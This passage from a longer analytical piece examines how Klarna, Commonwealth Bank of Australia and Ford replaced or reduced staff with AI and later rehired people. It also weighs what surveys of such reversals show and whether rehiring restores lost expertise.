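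Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, introduced an AI assistant in 2024 and stopped hiring for more than a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when making these changes and that the result was "lower quality", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Klarna started hiring people again and promised customers they could always speak to a human.

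The AI assistant kept its work and took on more. According to Klarna, it did as much work as 700 full-time agents in 2024. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that this had risen to 800 by May 2025. By November it was 853, and Siemiatkowski put the savings at $60 million, according to CX Dive. His explanation was that AI is often better at simple tasks, such as checking a payment's status, while customers with complicated problems are happier with a skilled person.

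Klarna had also reported "no drop in consumer satisfaction" after introducing the assistant. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna's report could be true despite these complaints and the admission about quality. Suppose 90% of questions are simple, and satisfaction with those rises from 80% to 84% because the answers come faster. If satisfaction with the other 10% falls from 80% to 50%, the average rises to 80.6%, and a manager who looked only at the average would see no reason to change anything.

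CX Dive also points out that Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million to $50 million in a year, despite the claimed savings. But active customers rose by 32% in that time, so spending per customer fell by about 10%. These figures neither rule out savings from the AI nor confirm that they reached $60 million.

The evidence does not fully support reports that Klarna rehired the people it had replaced. CX Dive says that the company laid off workers, whereas Computer Weekly reports that its workforce shrank from about 5,500 to below 3,000 as people left and AI took on their work. Siemiatkowski described the new recruits as "skilled agents who truly understand and love our product", in contrast to the outsourced agents with rigid scripts that customer service has traditionally relied on. Klarna seems to have raised its acceptance threshold for hard questions but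 not for easy ones.

### Commonwealth Bank's employees

In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot that asks callers what they need and passes them to a specialist if necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The next month the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, and staff supplied the evidence against the cut.

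The bank claimed that the bot was reducing the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reports that employees said calls were increasing, managers were offering overtime and team leaders were answering phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. After weeks of pressure, the bank told Information Age that it had made an "error", that the jobs were not redundant and that it had apologised. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move to another job in the bank or take the redundancy payment.

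The bank admitted to misjudging how many people it needed. It did not say that the bot had served customers badly, and call volumes don't show whether it had. The cut was also small, less than 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact centre staff. Still, the employees knew something the managers had missed in their assessment, and they had a union and a tribunal to make the managers listen, while a freelancer who sees a client's quality fall has neither.

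The bank continued to automate its customer service. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that handles more than two million conversations a month. It answers simple questions, follows a fixed procedure for matters such as fraud disputes, and passes customers who seem vulnerable to a person. By the bank's count, 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 ended without the customer having to switch channels. That figure excludes the roughly 50,000 phone calls a day, and unless the bank follows up, it may be hard to tell customers who gave up from those who got an answer.

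At the same time, the bank is spending A$140 million on branches, extra staff and better links between its app, phone lines and branches, according to Willing (2026) in *CommBank Invests AU$140MN in Human Support for Complex Customer Service Needs*. Like Klarna, it has divided the work by difficulty.

### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford's change of course is the best known of these cases and the most distorted by news coverage. Bradley (2026), in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, and Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* both present Ford as a company that replaced people with AI and regretted it.

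The Bloomberg report behind these articles, which TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* appears to reproduce, makes narrower claims. Ford told reporters in June 2026 that it had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, many of them former employees and others from suppliers. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. The report does not say that Ford had dismissed these engineers to make way for AI.

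Some of the specialists had never left Ford. In a statement quoted by Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, the company said it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent". Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces the shortage of expertise to a restructuring in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out.

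The dates also don't fit the headlines. The hiring took place over the three years before June 2026, so it began around the middle of 2023. Bradley's evidence for Ford's rush into AI is an earnings call about the third quarter of 2025, when the hiring had already been going on for about two years.

AI did play a part, though. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had "mistakenly" thought it could feed its design requirements to AI and get a high-quality product. Ford had lost engineers through ordinary staff cuts and departures. TechSpot explains that much of what they knew had never been written down, so it was missing from the data used to train the AI, and Ford found that the AI could not supply it.

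Much of this AI is also very different from a system that drafts reports. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes smartphone cameras that check hoses and electrical connections on the assembly line and alert the operator to a bad one. Ford has kept these cameras, more than 1,000 of them in 33 plants, and has added more than 100,000 automated software tests. Even the official record is inconsistent about how far AI was to blame. The OECD's entry is titled *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), but a note there on one of the underlying articles reports "no indication of harm or malfunction caused by these AI systems".

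The veterans run compulsory design reviews before parts reach the factory, looking for any that might fail. They also reprogram the AI tools and teach younger engineers. Carscoops gives the example of Samuel Matt, whose team found during early testing that part of the manual tailgate closure on a new version of the Explorer didn't work.

Ford rose from tenth among mainstream brands in 2025 to first in 2026 in J.D. Power's survey of new cars. The veterans probably helped, but Ford changed much else. In 2023 it put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one manager. It set up a 40-person team to test software early, and it now tests vehicles to the equivalent of 225,000 miles. According to a post quoted by TTNews, infotainment improved most. The software tests may have contributed as much to that improvement as the veterans did.

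The survey also covers only the first 90 days of ownership. Ford is still the most recalled carmaker in America, and Rogelberg reports that the company expects more than $1 billion in warranty and materials costs this year. Galhotra reasonably calls recalls a lagging indicator, since many recalled cars were designed years ago, but this also means nobody yet knows whether the newer cars will last better. Even in an industry with warranties, dealers' repair records and a safety regulator, it takes years to see the full result of a decision about quality.

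### How common reversals are

Two surveys suggest that many employers have rehired after AI-related job cuts. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, reports that 32% of organisations that had made such cuts later rehired. SHL, which sells tests for selecting and assessing staff, puts rehiring at 19.1% of its US respondents in October 2026. Both companies gain if employers decide they need help choosing which jobs to cut or whom to hire.

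The two percentages have different bases, so they may be closer than they look. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, 60% of organisations had cut headcount in anticipation of AI. If 32% of those had rehired, that would be 19% of all organisations, almost exactly SHL's figure. The match could easily be luck, because the surveys covered different people in different countries, and the comparison is valid only if SHL's respondents include people whose employers made no cuts.

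This many employers could plausibly have brought somebody back, but these figures, like those on job cuts, count employers rather than jobs. If 32% of employers each refilled a tenth of the jobs they had cut, and all employers had cut the same number, only about 3% of the lost jobs would have returned.

"Rehiring" can also mean different things. Ford promoted some of its specialists and took others from suppliers, Commonwealth Bank cancelled redundancies, and Klarna recruited for a different kind of job. A manager at any of the three might say yes if asked whether the company had rehired. Large employers also refill some posts after almost any round of cuts. To show that AI-related cuts are mistaken unusually often, a survey would need to compare them with cuts made for other reasons.

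Public reversals are an even worse guide to how often AI lowers quality, because the public hears mostly about visible faults. The invented numbers in the table show how this could work.

| | Customer service | Professional advice |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that replace people with AI | 500 | 500 |
| Firms whose quality falls | 100 | 100 |
| Of those, firms whose clients notice within two years | 80 | 4 |
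| Firms that reverse the decision publicly | 40 | 2 |

Quality falls equally often in both fields, but someone who counted news stories would think AI was 20 times as likely to fail in customer service, and would hear little about the 800 firms where quality held. Counting reversals therefore misses both failures that clients can't detect and successes that aren't news. Journalists can also distort a case to fit the story readers expect, as happened with Ford.

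For credence goods, correction is slow even after something has visibly gone wrong. A company that loses a tax dispute has to work out whether its adviser was careless, the law was unclear or the tax office was wrong. It usually has to pay a second expert to find out, before it knows whether it has a claim. Meanwhile, the adviser who switched to AI may have served hundreds of other clients in the same way. This is one reason the detection lag can be long enough to make cutting quality profitable.

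### Whether rehiring restores skills

When Ford hired an engineer with 30 years' experience, it got back a skill that somebody had paid to develop long before. If the engineer came from a supplier, the supplier lost that skill. If Ford promoted someone, the skill moved to where it was more useful. None of these moves gave the industry another experienced engineer, although bringing someone out of retirement does bring an unused skill back into use.

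The number of veterans available for hire falls over time. If 10% stop working each year and nobody replaces them, 59% are left after five years and 35% after ten. Firms that cut training in the same period may also need these veterans at the same time, so a firm that plans to rehire expertise later is relying on other firms to have kept theirs.

How soon a firm reverses its decision matters too. Commonwealth Bank did so within weeks and let the 45 workers choose whether to stay, so it had little to rebuild. Klarna took over a year, and Leggett says it had lost agents who knew the company well. Rehiring the same people may not restore the lost skills if they have stopped doing the work, as the Finnish accountants had while still at their company.

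Only the other part of the veterans' job, teaching, builds new skill. Ford says that its specialists work alongside newer engineers and are "teaching the next generation to prevent problems before they ever start". Rosenholtz suspects that the veterans have come back temporarily to train the AI that will replace them. That is speculation, but improving AI tools and teaching engineers do compete for the veterans' time, and improving a tool shows results sooner than training a graduate. Ford could measure how much its younger engineers have learned by having them review some designs before the veterans do, then comparing how many problems each group finds.
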